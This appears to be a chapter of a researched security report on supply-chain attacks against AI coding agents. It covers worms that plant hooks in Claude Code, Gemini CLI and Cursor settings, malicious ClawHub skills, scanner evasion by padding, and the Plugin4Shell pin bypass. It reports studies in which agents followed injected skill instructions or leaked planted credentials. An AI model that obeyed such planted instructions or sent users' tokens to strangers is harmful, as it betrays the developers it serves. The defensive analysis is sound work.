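Only Cursor's launcher depended on persuading a model. The npm launcher didn't need an agent, but an agent makes it more dangerous because agents routinely run tests, and Zhu and colleagues found that Codex was most likely to leak a secret during that task.

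SafeDep suspected a stolen access token from the start, and GitHub's logs later confirmed it. The maintainer had created the token on 17 January for GitHub's command-line tool. A token works without the account's password or two-factor login, so neither protected the account. In May the maintainer had replaced tokens and rebuilt both laptops from scratch, but the January token still worked in June. GitHub groups all the tokens for one application under a single authorisation, and revoking one token leaves the authorisation and its other tokens valid. SafeDep thinks the worm most likely took the token during the TanStack wave. If so, that infection led to the next one through a token nobody knew was still valid.

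The maintainer could not warn anyone at first because GitHub had suspended the account. The maintainer's wife published the disclosure instead. According to the maintainer's statement, reposted on tech-for-dev, the worm never reached the published packages because the npm tokens had already expired. The worm endangered people who worked on the library's source code, but not those who only installed the library.

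SafeDep then looked for other victims. GitHub's code search skips files larger than about 384 KB, and the malware was more than ten times that size, so SafeDep instead searched for the small launchers and found them in 123 repositories.

### How many repositories Miasma reached

SafeDep uses the number 123 twice, with different meanings. On 5 June it was the number of repositories the search had found. (SafeDep's article on configuration files, a day later, gives 121 and doesn't explain the difference.) The second 123 dates from 11 June, when SafeDep rechecked the 5 June list and added a new search.

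| State of the 123 listed repositories on 11 June | Number |
|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 |
| Cleaned and still online | 21 |
| Disabled, deleted or made private | 16 |

The new search found another 37 infected repositories, which brought the total back to 123. They belonged to 56 accounts and had the malware on 665 branches (parallel versions of a project). The owners included a Nigerian bank, a cryptocurrency exchange and students on a university course. Nearly all the repositories that had been cleaned belonged to someone with a security team or to a maintainer who had followed the incident closely.

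SafeDep overstates the risk when it warns that anyone who clones one of these repositories and opens it in an affected tool runs the malware. A clone normally opens on the default branch, which was clean in many of these repositories. The new search covers only default branches and returned 58 repositories, which suggests that in about half of the 123 the malware was only on side branches. A newcomer to one of those repositories would not run the malware without switching branches, though a regular contributor might well switch.

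The side branches stayed infected because the worm had disguised its commits. SafeDep catalogued 808 commits that introduced the malware, and all but three carried the real maintainer's name and email address. The worm dated them between 2013 and 2026 to fit each branch's history. Git accepts whatever name and date the committing program supplies, so its history is weaker evidence of who wrote a line than it appears to be. The maintainers of MeterSphere, a software testing project, cleaned the default branch on 8 June, but three other branches still contained the malware three days later.

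Press coverage mostly used another figure. Constantin (2026), in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, which may include some it disabled as a precaution. Only 16 repositories on SafeDep's list were offline by 11 June, so most of the 73 either were never on the list or had been restored by then. In one confirmed case, the worm used a real Microsoft contributor's token to push a commit, backdated to 2020, to an unused branch of Azure's durabletask project.

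These counts don't measure how many developers ran the malware, and they leave out later copies. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports that someone published Miasma's source code, as had happened with Mini Shai-Hulud, and that Miasma has a built-in function for tampering with AI tools' settings. Other attackers had reached a similar design, independently or by imitation. *IronWorm* (2026), which the software security company JFrog published on the day of the Miasma attack, describes a different worm that also committed itself to its victims' repositories.

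### ChainDrop and testmetest

In August 2026 the ChainDrop worm combined npm packages with planted settings on a much larger scale. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) traces it to a malicious commit in the repository of keyv, a widely used storage library. Some of the packages it reached had over 150 million downloads a week. According to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*, ChainDrop added a Claude Code hook and a VS Code task that restarted it when someone opened an infected repository. Unit 42 found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's pattern for storing stolen data, so they are not comparable with the repositories in which Miasma planted launchers.

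The testmetest campaign is named after the ending of its npm package names. SafeDep reported it on 21 and 22 October, when it looked like a trial run without real victims. On 26 October JFrog published a longer investigation that found victims and counted 42 armed repositories. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), a German news report on JFrog's analysis, says the 42 belonged to 11 legitimate owners. It also lists 25 package names with 82 versions, but says JFrog found malicious versions of only 15 of the packages. The rest seem to have been decoys.

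The attackers had been hijacking accounts since July and used a script to alter many repositories in late September. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) attributes the campaign to stolen developer credentials. As with Miasma, the new commits carried dates copied from each project's real history. The malware would start through hooks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and through a task in VS Code. For Cursor, the attackers added a tool server and a rules file.

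JFrog's report came about a month after the scripted wave, partly because the encrypted files, at around 13 MB, were too large for GitHub's search index and its usual interface for fetching file contents. The malware also stayed inactive when it detected a CI job, a container or a debugger. A reviewer who opens a suspicious project in a container and sees nothing happen has therefore learned little, although this worm would have stayed inactive for a developer who always works in a container. JFrog could not decrypt 27 files of apparently stolen data, so the number of people affected is unknown.

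### Why an old decision to trust stops being reliable

Opening a project infected with Miasma in VS Code or Claude Code can run the malware immediately if the user has already trusted the folder. A contributor who trusted it in January and downloads the latest changes in June sees no trust prompt, because the program has saved the earlier answer. Someone who clones the project for the first time in June does see the prompt. This explains why two of SafeDep's articles on Miasma seem to disagree. The original analysis says that opening an infected project runs the malware "with no further interaction", while the article on configuration files says that most launchers of this kind wait for a one-time trust prompt.

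This means the prompt least protects the people who work on a project most, and they hold the credentials that let a worm spread. They also have the best reasons to trust the project. The contributor in this example made no mistake in January, because the maintainers were honest and still are. Since then, someone else has become able to write to the repository under the maintainers' names.

A thief with a maintainer's token is an untrusted source, but people who are prompted to trust a folder judge it by its owner. Owning the repository doesn't protect someone either. The maintainer whose five repositories Miasma altered could have infected a newly rebuilt laptop by opening one of them to see what was wrong.

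Trust in a folder could instead cover only the contents the user has seen, or it could expire. If it expired after every session, users would be asked each morning about projects that hadn't changed, and would soon answer without reading. Asking again only when a setting that can run a program has changed seems much better, because settings change far less often than code.

### Which controls fit

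Some products already ask again when settings change. Codex asks the user to review hook definitions, so it would hold back a newly planted hook even in a trusted folder. Cursor asks again about tool servers, which should have caught the tool-server part of testmetest, though not the rules file beside it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the two programs that Miasma's hooks targeted, rely on the user's saved answer about whether to trust the folder. Gemini CLI therefore lists a project's contents when the project is new to the user, but not when a worm has just altered it.

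Renewed consent offers limited protection on machines that are already infected. Malware that can edit the user's settings can probably also edit the record of what the user has approved, unless the program keeps that record somewhere the user's account can't write to. Employers' managed settings come closest to this, since changing them normally requires administrator rights.

The repository's owners can act earlier. SafeDep advises treating every change to the settings folders of agents and editors as a change to executable code, and says most review workflows ignore these folders. On GitHub, a project can name *code owners* for particular files and refuse any change to a protected branch that the code owners haven't approved. This would have stopped the direct pushes to main branches, unless the stolen token belonged to someone allowed to bypass the rule. GitHub can also refuse unsigned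 commits on a protected branch, and the commits to the five repositories were unsigned.

But these rules fit the victims poorly. Many of the infected repositories had only one maintainer, who had nobody to ask for a second approval. Projects also tend to protect the main branch and leave side branches open so that people can work, and most of the lasting infections were on side branches. For a lone maintainer, requiring signatures is probably more useful than requiring review, because it needs no second person and a stolen access token doesn't contain the signing key.

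Detecting the worm on the developer's machine is hard. Antipov reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, studied 14 behaviours of SANDWORM_MODE and got a noticeable signal from nine, but could write only two rules precise enough to use for customer alerts. The worm's behaviour looked much like that of build systems and coding agents, which also run commands, edit files, handle credentials and push code. A new start-up hook in a settings file is easier to notice than stolen credentials in ordinary traffic, which is another reason to check settings when they change.

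SafeDep recommends revoking an application's whole authorisation on GitHub after an infection, since revoking single tokens failed in the Miasma case. It also tells owners to search every branch for the malware itself and to disregard the author's name on a commit. Akamai found that the TanStack version left a program running in the background that erased the victim's home directory if someone revoked the stolen token. Anyone who finds that version should therefore disconnect the machine and remove the program before revoking anything.

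Tidetable's two maintainers can require each other's approval for changes to `.claude/`, `.mcp.json`, `package.json` and the workflow files, and can apply the rule to every branch still in use. They relied on the project's settings because they knew who wrote them, which is a good reason only while nobody else has their tokens. So they have to check what changed in those files before starting a session, even when the commit has their own name on it.

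## Skills from a public marketplace: ClawHub

One of Tidetable's maintainers copied the project's release-notes skill from a public marketplace, where almost anyone can publish. The maintainers don't know who wrote the skill, as they do with their project settings. In early 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to one such marketplace, ClawHub.

### How an agent loads a skill

A skill is a folder that contains a file called `SKILL.md` and often scripts, reference documents or templates. `SKILL.md` opens with the skill's name and a short description of when to use it, followed by the full instructions. In an example from Red Hat (2026), the description covers extracting text from PDF files, filling in forms and merging documents.

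Agents load a skill in stages. According to *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the agent program first puts each skill's name, location and description in the system prompt. The model opens the full instructions only when a request seems to fit the description, and it runs the scripts only if the instructions call for them. This saves space, but it puts a stranger's description in the system prompt of every session, even when nobody uses the skill. The model can also start following a skill that the user didn't ask for by name.

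Skills combine advice and code because many tasks need both. A script can collect Tidetable's recent changes reliably, while the text guides the model in choosing the ones readers will care about. An attacker can use the same combination to split a harmful action into two parts that each look harmless. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation skill whose instructions require a backup after every edit. A separate script makes the "backup" by sending the file to a third party's server. The instruction looks routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files.

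According to *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agent programs typically deliver a skill's text as a user message, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md.

### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

Claude Code can run commands from a skill file before the model reads it. This feature is Anthropic's extension to an open standard that several companies' agents support. For example, a skill that summarises a developer's changes can use it to fetch those changes, so the model has them when it starts.

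Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows how this feature can defeat a cautious model. The researchers began with Clawsights, a real skill that offered to rank Claude Code users on a leaderboard. Its instructions had the agent send the user's GitHub token to the leaderboard's site with a usage report. The researchers redirected the upload to their own server and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which identified the upload as theft and refused.

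They then changed the skill so that Claude Code sent the token while it was still preparing the text. The model refused to run the skill after reading the result, but the token had already been sent. In later tests, Opus 4.7 ran a version of the skill without detecting the theft. Datadog Security Labs warns against generalising from this, but the result shows that a newer model is not always more careful.

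Employers can switch off these advance commands for every skill that doesn't come from their own managed settings. That seems a good default for anyone who uses skills written by strangers, because the model can still run the same commands later, after it has read the instructions and subject to the permission rules.

Developers also have to know where an agent looks for skills. Claude Code loads them from the user's personal folder, the project, its subfolders and any installed plugins. It also loads them from any extra folder the user has added for reference, where it normally ignores configuration. If two skills have the same name, the employer's version overrides the user's, and the user's overrides the project's. This is safer than the rule for general settings, under which the repository's settings override the user's.

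### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed. According to Snyk (2026), publishing there in early February 2026 required only a `SKILL.md` file and a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub didn't review skills for security or require authors to sign them. Daily submissions had risen from under 50 in mid-January to over 500.

*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 3 February 2026) reports that the company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, trading bots, YouTube tools and similar products, often under names that resembled popular ones. Their documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was malware that steals passwords,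 browser data and wallets. On Windows, the malware came in a password-protected archive, which kept automated antivirus scanners from inspecting it.

Fake installers predate agent skills, and Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *MalSkillBench* that most malicious skills are conventional malware packaged as skills. The main change, they argue, is when the harmful step happens. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, while a malicious skill runs as an agent works on a task, so reading credentials can pass for setting up a login. The agent may also run the installer itself, without a person looking at the download page.

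A few skills used methods more specific to agents. One in Guo and colleagues' collection added a session-start hook to Claude Code's settings, much as the Miasma worm did in repositories. The hook kept running after the user had stopped using the skill.

Later reports gave larger totals. Zhao and colleagues cite a count of more than 824 malicious skills after ClawHub had grown beyond 10,700 skills, and Guo and colleagues cite the Chinese security company Antiy, which counted 1,184 malicious uploads. These figures are compatible with Koi's. Koi counted the skills available at the time of its audit, while Antiy's total presumably includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Malicious skills made up about 12% of the registry in Koi's audit and about 8% at the later count, so the larger totals don't mean that a randomly chosen skill had become more dangerous.

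### Flawed skills and malicious skills

Snyk published ToxicSkills, a study of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh, on 5 February, two days after the report of Koi's audit. Snyk's scan found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills (36.8%) and a critical flaw in 534 (13.4%). Snyk confirmed that 76 skills were malicious, and eight of those were still available when it published the study.

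The gap between the first number and the last comes from what Snyk counted as a flaw.

| Severity | What the scanner looked for | Share of ClawHub skills |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hidden or deceptive instructions | 2.6% |
| Critical | Malicious code | 5.3% |
| Critical | Suspicious downloads | 10.9% |
| High | Careless handling of credentials | 7.1% |
| High | Passwords or keys written into the skill | 10.9% |
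| Medium | Reading content that third parties wrote | 17.7% |
| Medium | Fetching code or instructions while running | 2.9% |
| Medium | Direct access to money | 8.7% |

The most common finding, reading third-party content, applies to any skill that summarises web pages. An honest author could easily trigger all five of the high and medium categories, and might trigger the category for suspicious downloads by linking to an unfamiliar developer's program. The author of a malicious skill is the attacker, while a flawed skill may help an attacker later, for example by reading a web page that contains a prompt injection.

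Snyk's headline blurred this distinction by describing all 1,467 flawed skills as "malicious payloads", and *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the error. The correct number is 76, although this is a minimum because people reviewed only hundreds of the 3,984 skills by hand. Koi found many more malicious skills in a smaller sample at almost the same time.

A registry page for a single skill shows the same difference. skills.sh's *datadog* (2026) marks a skill for reading server logs as a high-risk failure because it asks the user for API keys, which the model then sees, and because outsiders can influence the log entries it reads. Both are weaknesses, but neither suggests that the skill's author meant harm. Clawsights is harder to classify. Datadog Security Labs calls it a clear attempt to steal credentials but doesn't report what the site did with the tokens, and a careless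 developer might have wanted them only to confirm who each user was. Users should refuse the skill in either case, but researchers have to decide whether to count it as malicious.

Sources also use the term "prompt injection" differently, which probably explains why Snyk found it in 91% of the confirmed malicious skills, while Guo and colleagues found it nearly absent from the 703 real ones they collected. Snyk's scanner counts a disguised download command in a fake prerequisite as prompt injection, whereas Guo and colleagues class such skills mainly as delivering malware.

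Scanners also misjudge skills when they ignore the repository a skill comes from. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that at least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills on skills.sh, and argues for analysis that takes the repository into account. *SkillJect* (2026), in its review of earlier work, also notes that inspecting skills alone may overestimate malice. For instance, uploading a file to an unfamiliar address looks like theft until the repository shows that the address belongs to the project's own service. However, an attacker can mislead a reviewer by writing a convincing repository.

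The studies that confirmed malice by closer checks give much lower rates than the scanners do.

| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's audit, reported by Underhill | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |

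The last three are minimums, since a malicious skill that the first automated pass missed never reached a human reviewer. They also cover different dates and registries, so the table doesn't prove that marketplaces became safer over the year. Still, a user choosing at random from a large registry today is much less likely to pick a malicious skill than the early ClawHub figures suggest. But users don't choose at random, and the ClawHavoc attackers imitated the kinds of skill that many people search for.

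### What ClawHub's scanning missed

After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that these checks flag as malicious. ClawScan examines the files without running them, according to ClawHub's audit page for one skill, *Agent Skills Context* (2026).

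Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nevertheless found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two of them posed as trading assistants for Mac users and sent the agent to malware disguised as a prerequisite. More than 300 ClawHavoc skills had used the same pattern, and security companies had described it publicly three months earlier. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two trading skills and returned no verdict on the other.

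A third skill's README began with a malicious command, followed by 22 MB of padding. Many scanners skip files of that size, and VirusTotal reported the skill as clean. JFrog had already described this skill in March, so ClawHub had also failed to act on a public report.

The other two skills contained no malware for an antivirus engine to recognise. One was described as a tool for comparing banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It instructed the agent always to give the publisher's referral links. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token cheaply before giving the agents any, and could then sell at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

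These two cases are hard to catch with any scanner that looks for password theft or attacks on the machine. The financial adviser harmed its users through its advice, and a skill is supposed to shape the agent's advice. To recognize the harm, a reviewer has to ask who benefits from the instructions.

OpenClaw deleted the five skills and banned their publishers, and on 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't tell from the five cases how often the scanning fails. Zhao and colleagues provide more informative evidence, having confirmed 627 malicious skills in a snapshot of 66,157. Wang and colleagues put ClawHub at just over 30,000 skills in March, so the snapshot must date from after the scanning began. Apparently, several hundred malicious skills had either got past the scanners or stayed online from earlier.

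### How well scanners detect malicious skills

Guo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of scanners, using 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from real attacks, took 27 from other tools' test files, and generated the rest with a language model whose safety training had been removed. They ran each generated skill with a coding agent in a sandbox. They kept a skill containing harmful code only if they saw signs of the intended harm, and a second model judged the skills that attacked through text alone.

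The table shows four of the twelve set-ups they tested.

| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Real malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal did far better on the real attacks because most of them delivered recognisable malware. It caught 99.3% of those that did, but only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. Guo and colleagues conclude that testing on real attacks alone is misleading. It is misleading for a registry that wants to predict what VirusTotal will catch once attackers adapt, but it is a fair guide to what VirusTotal would have caught so far.

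VirusTotal's low rate of false alarms also needs a caveat, because the benign skills were popular ones that had passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal. The test set therefore probably contained few benign skills that VirusTotal would flag.

Sentry's scanner with a language model had the highest detection rate, 98.4%, but it also flagged 23.4% of the benign skills. If one skill in a hundred is malicious, which is close to the rate that Zhao and colleagues found, then among 10,000 skills this scanner would catch about 98 of the 100 malicious ones and flag some 2,300 benign ones. Only one flagged skill in 25 would be malicious. A registry can't block skills on that basis, but it could use the score to decide which skills people review first, as *SkillScreen* (2026) proposes for a detector that reads only a skill's text. That detector leaves attacks hidden entirely in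 the code to other tools.

Language models have this problem because a legitimate skill and a malicious one may both install a helper or request a token, and the difference is whether the advertised task needs it. Scanners also tend to do worse when the attack is only in the written instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught about 99% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. Guo and colleagues say in their summary that even the strongest detector collapses on such attacks, but in their detailed results Sentry's detector caught 97.6% of them.

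Chen and colleagues tested how well a scanner can detect malicious skills without a language model. Their scanner scores suspicious patterns in a skill's text and scripts, such as code that reads a credential, encodes it and sends it away. For the test, they built 266 malicious skills covering 16 types of attack, mostly by adding harmful material to real skills, and mixed them with 2,000 benign ones.

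| Type of attack | Malicious samples | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 28 | 93% |
| Hiding code inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Encoded commands | 29 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Running a remote script | 29 | 28% |
| Destroying files on the machine | 11 | 0% |

Overall, the scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills. It missed every destructive skill because deleting a developer's work uses the same ordinary commands as cleaning up temporary files. It caught only the prompt injections that also contained code. With only 11 or 12 samples of each of these two types, their detection rates are imprecise, but the explanation for the failures is convincing.

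Chen and colleagues also scored the main files of 138,133 real skills, but not their scripts, and flagged 1.75%. They call this a lower bound on risky content. The share of malicious skills could be lower, because the highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which need the same commands and network access that attackers use.

### Whether agents follow malicious skills

If a malicious skill passes the scanners, the model may still refuse to follow it. But defences that separate instructions from data don't help much, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

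Schmotz and colleagues added harmful instructions to 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, which gave 202 test cases for agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Some instructions, such as deleting files, were plainly harmful, while the harm of others depended on context. For example, copying each document to a central server is sensible if the employer runs the server but theft if a stranger does. The researchers tested these cases with a policy in the system prompt that either allowed or forbade the action.

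The attacks succeeded in up to 80% of cases, depending on the model. For the plainly harmful instructions, the researchers also tried five variations that changed the skill, the instruction's position in the file or the user's task. Against most of the models, more than half of these instructions worked at least once. An attacker can make similar repeated attempts by publishing many similar skills.

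Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem, because whether an instruction is harmful depends on what the user has authorised. They are right that no model can guess which servers an employer approves. But some of the attacks they counted succeeded even though the policy explicitly forbade the action. Better training could plausibly reduce those failures, since the model had the information it needed to refuse. The models they tested date from February 2026 or earlier, so current ones may already do better.

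Chen and colleagues saw far fewer successful thefts in a smaller comparison. In a sandbox with planted credentials, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the secret in one of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models received partly different samples, so these results are weak evidence about which is safer. Neither rate is directly comparable to the 80%, because many of the attacks had aims other than stealing the planted secret. Claude often named the threat without formally refusing, and sometimes carried out part of the task anyway.

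Outsiders can also influence the skills that an agent writes for itself. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SKILLPOISON* by choosing which of its successful experiences an agent learned from.

### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, users of Cursor's extension marketplace could download an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. An editor extension is a program, so the attack didn't need a skill or a model to carry it out. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension tried to add the attacker's login key to the user's machine and open a lasting connection to it. On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because turning on remote login requires administrator rights. The extension still sent details of the machine to the attacker and installed scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled it.

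The copy was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. The first notice named one affected version, but Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, names two.

The breach began with a storage key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company it used for training and running models. The attacker used this key to copy records of old coding sessions, a few of which contained credentials, and then used those credentials to reach other systems. A credential stolen during the breach let the attacker replace files in the cache from which Cursor served extensions. The attacker did not trick Anthropic or Open VSX, the registry that supplies the marketplace.

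A user who checked the publisher's name would have seen the correct name, and a scan of the copy in Open VSX would have found nothing wrong. A skill registry has the same weakness if it scans a file when the author uploads it but never compares that file with the one users download.

### Open publication, review and clean scans

The case for letting anyone publish is that most contributors are honest and know things the marketplace's owner doesn't. By Zhao and colleagues' count, about 99% of ClawHub's skills were not confirmed as malicious. Manual review would also be slow. At 500 submissions a day and 20 minutes each, a registry would need about 20 full-time reviewers, not counting updates. A large company could afford them, but a volunteer project probably couldn't.

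Curation appears to help. Snyk's critical checks flagged none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh. The sample is small, so the true rate of flagged skills could still be a few per cent. A user with an unusual need may also find nothing suitable among the top 100.

A registry can also cap how many skills a new account may publish, which doesn't require reviewing everyone. The early attacks on ClawHub came mostly from one campaign, and two accounts published 81% of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected. Their method exaggerates this concentration, because they searched for more skills by accounts they already knew to be malicious. Even so, a cap would have slowed the campaign with little effect on honest authors. Attackers could respond by opening more accounts, so the registry would have to combine the cap with some form of review.

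That review should start with skills that include scripts, run commands in advance or require a download from elsewhere. A rule that covered only scripts would have missed much of ClawHavoc, whose harmful step was a line of documentation. Underhill advises users to remove any skill that requires an outside prerequisite. Following this advice would exclude some legitimate skills, but users can usually get a well-known tool from its official source instead.

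Tidetable's release-notes skill only has to read the project's history and write a text file, so the maintainers can run it without network access or credentials. Its script is also short enough for them to read first. If the skill's author turned out to be malicious, the worst likely result would be misleading release notes, which a maintainer could correct before publishing. A skill that manages cloud servers can't work under these limits, so the user needs good reason to trust its author.

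A clean scan is useful in both cases, but it means only that the scanner found nothing it recognised as malicious in the files it examined that day. VirusTotal's results suggest that this rules out most of the mass-produced malware seen so far. It doesn't cover files that the scanner skipped because of their size, or instructions that the skill fetches later. Snyk found that 21% of confirmed malicious skills fetched content while running, compared with 2.9% of all ClawHub skills. A malware scan also can't show that a skill's advice is honest. The result applies only to the version scanned, so someone who later takes over the skill's repository can change what users receive, unless those users have pinned the version they checked.

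## What a pinned version and a signed build record prove

A clean scan covers one version of a skill, so a user who relies on the scan has to keep receiving that version. *Pinning* is meant to ensure this by fixing a dependency to the exact version reviewed, usually by its commit hash. *Build provenance* is a signed record of which source, build system and workflow produced a finished package. In 2026 researchers found a way to bypass pins in four coding agents, and attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid build records.

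### What a commit hash guarantees

Git gives every saved state of a repository a *commit hash*, a 40-character string that it calculates from the files and their history. If someone changes one letter in one file, the new commit has a different hash. A reviewer can record the hash of the version they read, and a user can later use it to confirm that they have the same files. Names such as "main" or "v2" don't guarantee this, because the repository's owner can move them to different code.

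Red Hat warns that Claude Code plugin updates have no pinned version or content hash, so reinstalling a plugin installs whatever is on its default branch at that moment. This seems to describe the default behaviour, because a marketplace's catalogue can pin a plugin to a full commit hash.

Workloft's *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (2026) describes how a small firm began pinning. Until December, the firm had not fully pinned any of the 60 skills, plugins and tool-server packages on its main agent machine. It now stores a hash for each one and checks them all daily. The check gave the right answer in all ten planted test cases, including when nothing had changed. The firm's existing scanner missed all six alterations it was tested on.

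A hash check detects any change to a file, but it doesn't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update. Workloft therefore waits 14 days before it accepts a changed skill, unless someone overrides the delay with a written reason. Other users may discover a malicious release in that time, but the wait also delays security fixes.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin works only if the agent program confirms that it received the version it asked for. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw in four coding agents. Each agent requested the pinned commit of a plugin but never checked what had arrived. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to work. Nothing in the marketplace had to change, so reviewing its catalogue again would not have exposed the swap.

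The remedy is to compare the installed files' commit hash with the pin and stop if they differ. Ana Maria Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes this as a one-line fix. The table shows the situation on 27 September, when Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages.

| Agent | Fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes don't mention it |
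| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a check of pinned plugins; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | The changelog has no matching entry |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed that it will not patch a program it is retiring |

GitHub's documentation still described a pinned Copilot plugin as unaffected by later changes to the repository's branches, which AIR's finding contradicts. Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users, but anyone who keeps using it can't rely on its pins. Digital Matters found no CVE number or vendor advisory, so a company that uses advisories to decide when to update would have had no reason to treat the new versions of Claude Code or Codex as urgent.

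AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an installed plugin can change without any action by the user. The attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository, through a stolen account, a change of owner or a dishonest author. AIR had earlier counted 925 skills in use that were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. If that count is roughly right, control of a repository is not hard to get.

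AIR sells a competing safeguard. It runs its own marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and says in the same article that companies using them were not affected. That is a reason for caution about its counts, but much less so about the flaw, since OpenAI's changelog describes a matching fix. AIR's claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem is hard to accept, because RyotaK had reported one in Anthropic's GitHub action in January, months before AIR found Plugin4Shell.

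Pinning is still a reasonable defense against hijacked repositories. A new owner can add commits but can't alter an old one without changing its hash. An agent that checks the hash will keep installing the reviewed version or, if the new owner deletes it, install nothing.

### What a working pin leaves uncovered

In June 2026, AIR tested how far a skill could spread if its instructions pointed to a web page. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. After the skill had passed review, AIR changed the content behind the link, which left the skill's own files and their hash unchanged.

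AIR later wrote that it had built a malicious skill and seized control of those agents, whereas Constantin describes the skill as harmless. The number comes from AIR alone. But Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the pull request, the review and the file on GitHub, so the account of how the skill got into circulation doesn't depend only on the company's word. An instruction to fetch further instructions should be enough reason for a reviewer to refuse a pin, because the pin would fix that instruction but not the text the agent fetches.

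A user can also pin the wrong skill. In November AIR described TrojanPony, a campaign in which attackers hid malware in imitations of popular coding skills and used stolen credentials to infect other projects. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 自由時報, puts the number of affected GitHub repositories at 487. A developer who pinned one of the imitations would have received the same malware every time. Checking who published the skill would help, but a hash doesn't contain that information.

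Pinning has a drawback even when everyone is honest, because a pinned program keeps its known flaws. A project that had pinned the Claude Code GitHub Action to a version before 1.0.94 would have stayed vulnerable to the bypass RyotaK found until a maintainer changed the pin. Someone has to review new versions regularly, or the project will never update.

### What a build record contains

Most Tidetable users download a finished package from npm rather than the source repository. The package may contain files that the repository doesn't, and its hash doesn't show which source it was built from. A build record is supposed to link the package to its source.

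The main framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). It uses *attestations*, which are signed statements about a piece of software. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), an attestation contains one or more subjects, the type of claim, and the claim itself. The subjects are files, identified by hash. In SLSA build provenance, the claim names the source repository, the commit and the build workflow (Nesbitt, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, 2026).

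A record for Tidetable might state that GitHub's machines built this exact package from a specific commit in the Tidetable repository, using the project's release workflow. Someone who expects that repository and workflow can reject a package whose record lists different ones, or that has no record.

The three Build Levels differ in how hard the record is to falsify.

| Build Level | What it requires | Who could still make the record misleading |
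|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how someone built the package | Anyone who can publish the package |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Anyone who can influence the project's build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Whoever controls the build service |

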